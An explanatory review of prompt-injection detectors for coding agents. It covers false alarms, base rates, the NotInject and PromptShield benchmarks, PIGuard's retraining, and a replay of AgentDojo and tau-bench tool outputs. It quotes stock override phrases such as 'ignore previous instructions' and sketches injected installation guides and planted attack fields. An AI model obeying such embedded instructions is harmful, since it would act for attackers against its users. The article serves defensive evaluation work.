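# False alarms in prompt-injection detectors and what they cost coding agents

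## What a detector in front of an agent does, and what a false alarm is

A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is direct when someone types it into the model's input, and indirect when it arrives inside something the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. Coding agents are language models that work on software over many steps, reading files, fetching pages, running commands and editing code. They are heavily exposed to indirect injection because most of what they learn about a task comes from tool outputs, the text their tools return, and strangers wrote much of it.

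Many developers therefore use a detector, a classifier or prompted model that scores each incoming piece of text for whether it contains an injection and flags it if the score is high enough. Detectors catch some attacks, but they also flag harmless text, and then the agent loses a page it needed, a step, or the whole task. Flagging harmless text is called a false alarm, or false positive. The term also applies when a classifier that screens an agent's actions before they run blocks a harmless one.

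### Instructions and data in one string

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying weakness in its simplest form. An application designer writes a prompt *p*, such as a request to summarise the passage that follows. The application appends some data *d*, often from a third party, and the model receives the single string *p* + *d*. In the paper's example, *d* is the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, and the model returns a summary. If an attacker adds a sentence to the passage telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print "Injected", the model may do that instead. Both instructions are ordinary text in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Some applications add delimiters to mark where the data begins, but these are also tokens, and nothing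 enforces the boundary even if the model has been trained to respect it.

Agents add to the mixture because each tool output joins the context from which the model picks its next step. Liu (2026) observes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that text from a tool can redirect the model as easily as text the user typed. A blanket rule against following anything in a tool output would not work, because a developer who points an agent at an installation guide wants it to follow the guide. Ordinary web pages are also full of legitimate instructions, such as the button labels, navigation elements and help text that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention in *BrowseSafe++*.

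So the difference between an attack and a manual must lie in what the text asks for, whom it addresses and whether it serves the user's task. Most detectors have to judge this without knowing the task. Of the fifteen that Liu tested, only one could take the user's request as an input. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doubts that indirect injection has a permanent fix, which is part of why companies keep adding screening layers.

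### A migration guide on its way to the agent

In an invented example, a developer upgrades a bundling library, her build breaks, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent runs the build, works out from the error that the configuration format changed between versions 4 and 5, and fetches the library's migration guide. The guide contains this line: "Upgrading from version 4? Ignore the earlier steps and run the install command below." The maintainers wrote the line for human readers, and the command would fix the build.

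The fetch tool downloads the page and converts it to plain text, which goes to the detector. Small detectors accept only a limited length, so some split a long text into segments and use the highest segment score. A single sentence can therefore cause a long page to be flagged. In this case, the segment with "Ignore the earlier steps" scores 0.96 against a threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the page.

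If the page had passed, it would have gone to a summariser, a model call that condenses the page to the parts relevant to the error to keep menus and changelogs out of the agent's context. Other systems have a retriever at this point, which stores passages in an index and returns the ones that match a later query. The agent would have read about the install command only after the summariser or retriever had handled the page.

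When the detector removes the page, the summariser has no input and the agent gets an error or an empty result. The agent can fetch the guide again, but the unchanged text will get the same score. It can look for a substitute, but might find a blog post about version 4. Or it can write the configuration from memory, although version 5 may be newer than its training data. All of these use up steps, and if the agent guesses wrong, the developer has to find the bad edit. A false alarm in front of a retriever does longer-lasting damage because the guide never enters the index. Every later query about version 5 comes back without it, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing.

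Now suppose an attacker edits the guide so that the command installs his own package. The suspicious sentence stays the same, and only the package name changes. To pass the original guide and flag the edited one, a detector would need information about the package that the text alone may not provide.

False alarms do not require suspicious wording. Liu reports a case from AgentDojo, a suite of simulated tasks for testing agents. A user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record containing the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, gives the record the maximum score of 1.00.

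### What the system does with a flag

The system around the detector can drop the flagged text, stop the task, ask a person, or pass the text on with a warning. The harm from a false alarm depends on which of these it does.

When a detector drops text, the agent loses whatever the text contained. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) distinguishes a block at the gateway, which is final because the input never reaches the model, from a refusal by the model itself, which a user can sometimes get around by rephrasing. How much the loss matters depends on whether the information is available elsewhere. Dropping only the flagged segment removes less text, but in the invented case it would still delete the paragraph that the agent went to fetch.

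Stopping the task is the most cautious response and the most disruptive when the alarm is false. The developer comes back to a half-repaired build and has to restart the agent or finish the work herself. Liu treats dropping an output and halting for a human as equally disruptive, and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. That count is fair for halting but somewhat harsh for dropping, since an agent that loses one of several equivalent pages may still finish.

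Asking a person preserves the page if the person approves it, but the agent has to wait (a long time, if it is running overnight) and the person has to read the passage and judge it. Somebody who has approved fifty harmless pages in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it, at which point the review no longer protects anything.

If the detector only adds a warning, the agent still receives the install command. It may distrust the command or spend a few steps checking the package, but it can still repair the build. However, a real injection also reaches the model, so the defence depends on how the model reacts to the warning. The model may not heed it, since Chen and colleagues found that models often follow injections that the same models flag when asked to classify the page.

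### Keyword rules, small classifiers and prompted models

The oldest kind of detector matches text against a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and it is fast enough for very large searches. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases after deciding that machine-learning detectors would cost too much. But a phrase list cannot distinguish an attack from a quotation of one. The search produced 27,860 matches in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 as injections. Harmless matches came from tutorials, documentation, source-code examples and news articles about prompt injection. When Google's threat-intelligence teams ran a similar scan, most of the initial matches were benign, and many of those were in research papers and security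 articles. The teams passed the matches to Gemini, Google's language model, to classify the intent of the text, and then to human reviewers.

Small fine-tuned classifiers are the usual choice for screening every tool output. A developer takes a small pre-trained language model (those in Liu's comparison have 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and trains it to score text, using labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. If the word "ignore" is much more common in the attacks than in the harmless text, the word itself counts as evidence of an attack.

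A prompted general model needs no such training. The operator gives it the text and asks whether the text contains an injection. In Liu's version, the model gets the user's request and one tool output, and judges whether the output pushes the assistant towards anything outside that request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. Unlike a phrase list, this method can take context into account, but it requires a full model call for every output. The frontier models that Chen and colleagues prompted as detectors still flagged between about 4% and 28% of harmless web pages. Many such systems also return a verdict without a usable score, and according to *BrowseSafe* (2025), operators cannot tune those systems to a chosen false-positive rate.

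Operators can combine these kinds of detectors. For example, Chen and colleagues collected their pages from a deployed browser agent that used both a language-model classifier and 25 pattern-matching cues.

These detectors all leave the agent unchanged. Of the two other families of defence, one trains the agent's model to ignore instructions found in data, and the other redesigns the system so that untrusted text never reaches the component that plans actions.

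### Threshold, detection rate, false-positive rate, precision

A detector gives each text a score, and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold. As *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out, a downstream system may take a low score as strong evidence of safety, so it may trust an attack that scores low.

The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of injected items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an injection. The table gives invented figures for one detector at two thresholds, screening 10,000 tool outputs, 100 of which contain an injection.

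| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 48% | 86% |

Raising the threshold removes nine in ten false alarms and lets 30 more attacks through. Every threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, so a detection rate means little without the FPR at which it was measured. Liu reports detection at an FPR of 1%, and acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test favours the detectors. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the outputs. The 1% rate is also per output, so the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher over a task with dozens of outputs.

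The rates also depend on which texts count as harmless, and researchers disagree about this. Khodayari and colleagues counted a match as an injection if it functioned as an instruction to an automated model. Chen and colleagues required an attempt to redirect an agent away from its task. Google found site owners whose pages instruct AI summarisers to add relevant context for readers, and classed this as benign. Flagging such a page would be correct under Khodayari and colleagues' definition but arguably a false alarm under Chen and colleagues' definition.

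### When almost nothing is an attack

Precision depends on one more quantity, the share of screened items that really are attacks, which statisticians call the prevalence or base rate. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula, with π for the prevalence:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all items that are attacks and get flagged. The second term of the denominator is the share that are harmless and get flagged. When π is tiny, 1 − π is almost 1, and false alarms far outnumber the correct flags.

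The base rate π is tiny on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about 8 Common Crawl pages per million. The figure rises to about 13 when every instance is counted, several of which may share a page, and finds from two other search services are added. Out of a million pages, even a detector that catches every injection but has an FPR of 1% would flag about 10,000 clean pages along with the 8 injected ones. Using 13 instead of 8 would still give about 10,000 false alarms. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

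| Injected pages per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (a balanced test set) | 500,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 8 (the open web) | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

On these figures, an agent that reads 100 random pages a day would lose one harmless page a day to false alarms and encounter an injected one about every three and a half years. For even half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to roughly the base rate, 8 in a million. Jacob and colleagues call this the base rate problem and conclude that a deployable detector needs an extremely low FPR.

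Published tests tend to resemble the top rows of the table. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Their own experiment used detectors that score the record of a finished session's tool calls rather than a single page, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare.

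The open-web figure is only a rough guide, because a phrase search misses injections in unusual wording, agents do not read pages at random, and the number of injections is changing. Google saw its malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But even with ten times as many injections, the bottom row would show 80 true alarms among 10,000 false ones.

The open-web rate doesn't apply to a targeted agent, because someone who wants to compromise a particular coding agent will plant the text where that agent is bound to look, perhaps in an issue on the repository it maintains. Job applicants have a similar motive to sway automated screeners, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a measurement that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, more than a thousand times the open-web rate. At that rate, half of the idealised detector's alarms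 would be real.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. At the open-web rate, the detector is worth using only if catching one injection prevents more harm than about 1,250 false alarms cause. That figure assumes the agent would have obeyed every injection. Khodayari and colleagues measured compliance of at most 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and at 8% the figure rises to more than 15,000. Preventing the theft of deployment credentials might well justify 15,000 warnings that the agent reads and moves past, but it is much harder to argue that it justifies 15,000 abandoned tasks.

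## Attack words in harmless sentences: NotInject, PIGuard and PromptShield

The detector in the invented example flagged the migration guide because of the words "Ignore the earlier steps". Detectors learn to associate such words with attacks from their training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, and "ignore" occurs in 300 of the attacks but in only 3 of the harmless texts. Of the 303 texts with the word, 99% are attacks, so the classifier can label them almost always correctly from that word alone, and the three exceptions barely affect its training. Outside the training set, where attacks are rare, most texts containing "ignore" are harmless. The word is especially common in software. Developers often ignore warnings, and the version-control system Git reads the names of files to skip from a list called .gitignore.

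A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. Training on labels alone does little to discourage shortcuts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed* that any function that separates the two classes satisfies the training objective, so the model doesn't have to account for the rest of the text.

Shire and Kim could see the shortcut directly because one of their detectors was a logistic regression, which has a single weight for each word. The model multiplies each weight by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Some of the largest weights belonged to filler words such as "and" and "the". A cluster of security words had the next largest, between 4.06 and 5.88, including "disregard", "instructions", "hidden", "internal", "system" and "tool". Several of these appear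 on almost any page of software documentation. If a word with a weight of 5 has a prominence of 0.3, it adds 1.5 to the sum and multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.5. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got an injection probability of 0.850, and a question about why a certain attack phrase is risky got 0.717.

Larger classifiers have no such list of weights to read. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked at attention, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a model's internal summary of a sentence. They gave ProtectAI v2, a leading open detector at the time, a question about whether the user could ignore a warning in some code. Attention was concentrated on "ignore", and the detector classed the question as an injection. This is weaker evidence than a regression weight, because attention does not show which word changed the verdict.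 Their test set gives firmer evidence.

### Building NotInject

Li and Liu use "over-defence" to mean a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences that contain trigger words, which are words common in attacks. To measure it, they needed harmless sentences full of trigger words, so they first identified the words.

They took one collection of known injections and one of ordinary user requests, counted the words in each, and ranked them from most to least frequent. For each word *w* they then computed a rank difference:

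Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Here R_b is the word's rank in the harmless (benign) collection and R_m is its rank in the malicious one. If "override" ranked 9,000th in the harmless collection and 200th in the malicious one (invented figures), the difference would be 8,800 and the word would go near the top of the list. The measure is crude because a rare word can rise thousands of places on a few extra occurrences, while a word that moves from 60th to 5th gains only 55 places despite a large change in use.

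Li and Liu therefore cleaned the list, first by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each candidate was especially frequent in malicious prompts. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words from 1 (rarely) to 5 (frequently), and the 113 words that averaged above 3 stayed on the list.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked the sentences for anything that worked as an injection, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The finished set, NotInject, has 339 sentences, all harmless, so any flag a detector raises is a false alarm. Of these sentences, 87 are technical queries about such things as programming, 84 are multilingual, and the rest are everyday questions and creative requests.

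### The scores

The table gives Li and Liu's accuracy figures as false-positive rates. "Ordinary harmless text" is the average across two other collections of benign prompts, and the attacks come from two public test sets.

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
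| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest evidence of relying on trigger words, because it flags sentences that contain them about three times as often as ordinary ones. Its false-alarm rate rises from 24% on sentences with one trigger word to 54% on those with three. Some of that rise may come from the subject matter, since 16 of the sentences with one trigger word are technical queries, compared with 41 of those with three.

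The top three rows are harder to interpret because these detectors flag most harmless text whatever words are in it, so their NotInject scores are weak evidence about trigger words. PromptGuard's score may also reflect a confusion over labels. It sorts text into benign, injection and jailbreak, and Jacob and colleagues found that it labeled even "hello!" an injection. Its developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by injection. When Jacob and colleagues counted that label, PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts in their own test. If Li and Liu counted the "injection" label instead, the 99.1% is a poor guide to how PromptGuard would behave when properly set up.

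At the bottom of the table, Llama Guard 3 almost never flags a NotInject sentence, but it also misses most attacks. Meta built it to moderate harmful content, not to detect injections. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues ran newer guard models on NotInject. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one attack word, 5.3% of those with two and 10.6% of those with three. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5%, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. These rates are far below those of 2024, but these models are also built to detect violence, hate and similar content, which a sentence about overriding a default setting doesn't contain. The upward trend in Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard is more informative, because it suggests that attack words still raise the scores of models built for another purpose.

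Lek and colleagues' own detector, LLaDA-Guard, also flagged none of the 339. It estimates how probable a text's words are if the text is safe and if it is unsafe, then picks the label under which they are more probable. Every word affects this choice, which should make it harder for one word to determine the label.

### Retraining on the words that set a detector off

To reduce over-defence, Li and Liu keep the usual kind of classifier but change its training data. They call the method Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF), "free" because it needs no ready-made set of over-defence examples. They named the resulting detector InjecGuard in 2024 and renamed it PIGuard when the work appeared at a conference in 2025.

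Li and Liu first train a detector in the ordinary way, starting from DeBERTaV3, a small pre-trained language model, and using data from 20 open collections. Some formats were scarce among the attacks, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more injections in 17 formats, including JSON, log files and configuration files.

Then they feed the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flags is one it has wrongly learned to associate with attacks. This check doesn't need a list of suspicious words, and it can find ones that no person would think of.

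GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences, each built around a random combination of one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and a language model screens the results. Li and Liu list 762 such sentences, presumably those that passed, among the roughly 61,000 harmless examples in their training data. These sentences are hard negatives, harmless examples chosen because they resemble attacks. Including them makes "ignore" a weaker predictor of the label, so the detector has to use more of the sentence.

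Finally, Li and Liu discard the first detector and train a new one from scratch on the enlarged data. The new detector flagged 12.7% of NotInject, compared with 31.9% when they continued training the old one instead, so the shortcut seems easier to prevent than to remove.

| Training data | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open collections | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
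| Plus attacks in scarce formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus harmless trigger sentences, retrained | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks in the second row improved every measure except over-defence, which got considerably worse. Adding the hard negatives then reversed that increase in over-defence without reducing detection. An established method for suppressing shortcuts lowered the false-alarm rate on NotInject almost as far, to 13.3%, but detection fell to 65.5%.

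Adding more hard negatives reduces false alarms, but the detector also catches fewer attacks. With 500 generated sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average score, but they appear to have computed that average on the same test sets they used to report results, which slightly inflates the result.

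A larger doubt is that the training data closely resembles the test. MOF never trains on NotInject itself, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of sentences from the same prompt template, with the same settings of one, two and three words. InjecGuard may therefore have learned in part to recognize GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences. On the hard negatives in a separate benchmark from the company Lakera, MOF reduced false alarms from 12.1% to 8.9%, a real but much smaller gain than on NotInject. Even with MOF, InjecGuard flags about one harmless text in seven, which would be intolerable for an agent that reads dozens of pages.

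### PromptShield: starting from the false-positive rate

Jacob and colleagues set the number of false alarms at a level an operator could accept, then measure how many attacks a detector still catches. Their *PromptShield* is both a benchmark and a family of detectors trained on it.

The data fall into two classes. Conversational data are requests that people type straight into a chatbot. Jacob and colleagues treat all of these as harmless, on the grounds that users have little reason to attack themselves. Application-structured data combine a designer's prompt with a piece of input, and only these can contain an injection. To make attacks, the researchers append a new task to harmless application-structured items. In some attacks, the new task follows a phrase that cancels the earlier instructions, a fake answer to the original task, or both. An attack and a harmless item may differ only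 in the last sentence or two, so their topics are of little help in telling them apart.

To guard against detectors memorising the cancelling phrases, the benchmark uses one set of 10 in its training attacks and a different set of 11 in its test attacks. But unlike NotInject, it has no harmless texts chosen because they contain attack words. A cancelling phrase is therefore still a reliable sign of an attack in the benchmark's data, although it can appear harmlessly in a migration guide.

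Jacob and colleagues scored the evaluation texts, computed the detection and false-positive rates at a range of thresholds, and interpolated to find a threshold close to the target. They did the same for the competing detectors. They acknowledge that they should have chosen the thresholds on separate validation data. The table gives the share of attacks detected at each target.

| Detector | FPR 1% | FPR 0.5% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.05% |
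|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, 279 million parameters | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard, 184 million | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

InjecGuard, the best of the earlier open detectors on NotInject, misses four in five attacks when its threshold is set to allow 1% false alarms. The smaller PromptShield has the same base model and catches twice as many attacks, so the training data matter a lot. The comparison favors PromptShield, though, because the same people assembled its training and test sets from similar sources and attack templates. Model size also matters. The 0% in the table means that no usable threshold gives the smaller model an FPR as low as 0.05%.

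A modest rise in the threshold often does little to reduce false alarms. Raising PromptGuard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 lowered the FPR only from 2.9% to 1.8%, because the detector gives many harmless texts a score of almost exactly 1. Lowering the FPR to 1% took a threshold of 0.99988, at which the detection rate had dropped from 22.8% to 12.8%.

Even the FPR in the strictest column is far too high for the open web. If 8 pages per million contain injections, the larger PromptShield at an FPR of 0.05% would raise about 500 false alarms per million pages and catch about 4 injections, or roughly 130 false alarms for each injection caught. The estimate is also shaky because the evaluation sample has some 24,000 texts, and 0.05% of them is a dozen at most.

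Jacob and colleagues also measured the effect of training on chat data. They set the threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on application data and applied it to chat. A detector trained without chat data flagged 0.32% of the harmless chat requests, and one trained with it flagged 0.06%. Adding the chat data also lowered detection from 70.9% to 53.7%. A company that screens all the traffic to its model might accept the lower detection rate. A developer who screens only the data entering one application has no chat to protect, and Jacob and colleagues suggest leaving the chat data out in that case. They did not test tool calls.

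### Hard negatives for a particular job

A detector that learns from examples which harmless texts to leave alone should get those examples from the setting where it will work. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried this in *CAPTURE* for six kinds of assistant, including one for Python code. Each harmless prompt consists of a realistic request, a linking phrase that contains a NotInject trigger word, and a second, relevant request. In one Python example, the user asks how functions work and then, "once that's obeyed", asks for a function that prints a greeting backwards. The phrasing is stilted, but the second request clearly belongs to the same conversation.

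ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate varied widely by subject. It flagged 27% of the harmless Python prompts, 49% of those about stocks and 82% of those about travel, so an average over subjects would be a poor guide to the false alarms a developer could expect on code. A prompted GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the Python prompts, but it had an advantage because GPT-4o had also written them.

Some of the other results look wrong. In five of the six subjects, InjecGuard misclassified more than 98% of both the attacks and the harmless prompts. Reversing its answers there would make nearly all of them correct, so swapped labels are a more likely explanation than a failure of the detector. In Python, the remaining subject, its figures look normal. It flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts and missed 36% of attacks.

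Kholkar and Ahuja then trained the CaptureGuard detectors, each on InjecGuard's open data plus generated examples from one subject. The Python version flagged 2.1% of harmless prompts and missed no attacks. On NotInject, however, CaptureGuard flagged 21%, compared with InjecGuard's 12.7%, even though its extra harmless examples contained NotInject's trigger words. Training on harmless examples in one style seems to reduce false alarms mainly for prompts in that style.

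*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) also measured how reducing false alarms affects detection. Its simple word-based detector was trained on attacks from a public contest against an email assistant and from BIPIA, a test set of injections hidden in emails, web pages, tables and code questions. The detector flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding part of NotInject to the training data cut the rate on the remaining sentences to 0.6%, while the F1 score on BIPIA, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold worked much worse. When NotInject false alarms were held to about 5%, one detector caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks.

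The training and test sentences came from the same small set, so the 0.6% shows how well the detector learned NotInject and can't be used to estimate false alarms on real mail. The larger system that Hashmi and colleagues built around this detector also checks whether a requested action matches what the user asked for. At its strict threshold, that system flagged 7 of the 339 NotInject sentences and detected 2.3% of 1,272 injections that NVIDIA had planted in simulated tool outputs. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted as a judge, flagged 6 of the 339 and detected 75% of the same injections. A detector that flags few NotInject sentences can therefore still miss nearly all the attacks an agent faces.

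Hashmi and colleagues also sorted a sample of their detector's false alarms on NotInject. Of these, 30% were technical instructions, 26% were discussions of security or software platforms, and 20% involved words with more than one meaning. Much of what a coding agent reads falls into the first two groups.

### What 339 short sentences can establish

NotInject is good at exposing detectors that rely heavily on attack words, but it is too small to show that a detector is ready for deployment. A detector that flags none of the 339 sentences could still have a true FPR of almost 0.9% on sentences of this kind, at 95% confidence, and PromptShield's targets go down to 0.05%. The sample is also too small for minor differences between detectors to mean much, though it can reveal large ones. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, adding one more detection technique to an existing system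 raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13.

The sentences are also short and stand alone, as a user's question would. Web pages and build logs are long, and a detector that splits one into segments can raise a false alarm on any segment. If each of 20 segments had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 18%, though real segments are not independent. Li and Liu's checks also removed any sentence that contained an injection instruction, so the set has no equivalent of a security article that quotes a complete attack. Pages of that kind filled the early results of the phrase searches on the open web.

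NotInject also doesn't cover false alarms unrelated to trigger words. PIGuard was trained specifically to avoid false alarms from trigger words, but in Liu's test it gave its maximum score to a record containing "Password updated." Its training data may explain this. Most of the harmless examples are instructions and chat requests, while the 435 examples that Li and Liu added in formats such as JSON, log files and configuration files were all attacks. A detector trained on that mixture could learn to treat the format of a tool output as a sign of an attack, much as earlier detectors did with the word "ignore".

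## Fifteen detectors on ordinary tool outputs: the AgentDojo and τ-bench replay

Liu ran fifteen downloadable detectors over 1,872 harmless tool outputs from two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to find out how common false alarms are. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a record with a single field, "message", whose value is "Password updated." AgentDojo's password tool returns this record whenever a password change succeeds. If the system halts on flagged outputs, an agent that correctly changes the password will fail that banking task every time, even with no attacker involved.

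The study's only author, Liu, used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Liu published the scripts, so others can rerun them, but the figures otherwise depend on Liu's review alone.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

In a normal benchmark run, a language model chooses the tool calls, so the outputs vary from run to run and a task can fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. Liu ran the calls without a model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a sequence of calls that solves each of its 97 tasks, partly so that researchers can plant injections where an agent will look. Liu executed those calls in the clean environment and recorded each output as the agent would see it. The environment contained no injections, so every output was harmless and no one had to judge borderline cases. This gave 339 outputs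 from office, Slack, travel and banking tasks.

Applying the same procedure to τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, gave 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. The two benchmarks have different authors, tools and output formats. AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a plain-text layout of field names and values, and τ-bench uses JSON.

To measure detection, Liu put an attack into every place in AgentDojo where a third party could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and repeated the calls. An output that differed from its clean counterpart counted as injected. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but YAML wraps long lines, so the search missed every output carrying one of the attack templates and labelled it harmless. Any detector that caught those attacks would have been scored as raising false alarms.

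τ-bench has no such places, so Liu appended attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on a marketplace would control.

### How many tasks the false alarms would stop

The table gives results for five of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs at the default threshold of 0.5. The detection columns use a stricter threshold, at which the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's successor to PromptGuard, and the table shows the larger of its two versions. Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs are 2026 detectors built for content that reaches agents.

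| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | τ-bench: outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
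| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% |

The last three detectors rarely flag a harmless output and still catch more than half of the attacks on both benchmarks, so a detector can be useful without blocking most tasks. The worst of the fifteen, a 2023 detector called JasperLS, would have stopped 672 of τ-bench's 675 tasks. Liu left out the Deepset and Fmops detectors, which had flagged about 94% of NotInject, because they flagged every passage from the README files that introduce software projects.

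No agent ran in the replay, so a blocked task is only a predicted failure. Detectors do reduce the number of tasks that live agents complete, though. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adding a detector cut the share of AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o finished under attack from 61% to 32%.

Testing on ordinary documents would not have revealed this. Liu also gave the detectors 7,504 harmless passages from READMEs, business emails and educational web pages. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, rates that would look acceptable to most teams. Qualifire Sentinel, another open detector, flagged 18.2% of the passages overall but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and none of τ-bench's. A team that compared the two detectors' false alarms on prose would have picked ProtectAI v2, which blocks 69% of AgentDojo tasks, over Sentinel, which blocks 3%.

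A detector's false alarms on one agent benchmark are a better guide to its false alarms on the other. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 between the detectors' FPRs on AgentDojo and τ-bench. The ranking was more stable than the rates, although Liu calls false-alarm behaviour in general a stable property of a detector. Prismor, a 1.5-billion-parameter detector, flagged 6.5% of AgentDojo's outputs and 46.2% of τ-bench's, while Meta's original PromptGuard flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's and 4.8% of τ-bench's. One benchmark can therefore show which detectors to be wary of, but not how many tasks a detector will block in another setting.

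Teams rarely have even that much information. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own detector, collects published results for comparison, and the false-positive rate is the metric that appears least often in them.

### Field names, badges and other formatting

The outputs that detectors wrongly flagged contained no instructions, so NotInject's trigger words explain few of these false alarms, many of which come from formatting.

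The READMEs that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, links and badges, the small status images at the top of many project pages. After Liu stripped the markup, PIGuard's FPR on READMEs fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Field names have a similar effect. When PIGuard received only the values in AgentDojo's YAML records, its FPR on one set of harmless outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught at the default threshold rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%. This fits the suspicion about PIGuard's training data, where all the examples Li and Liu added in structured formats were attacks.

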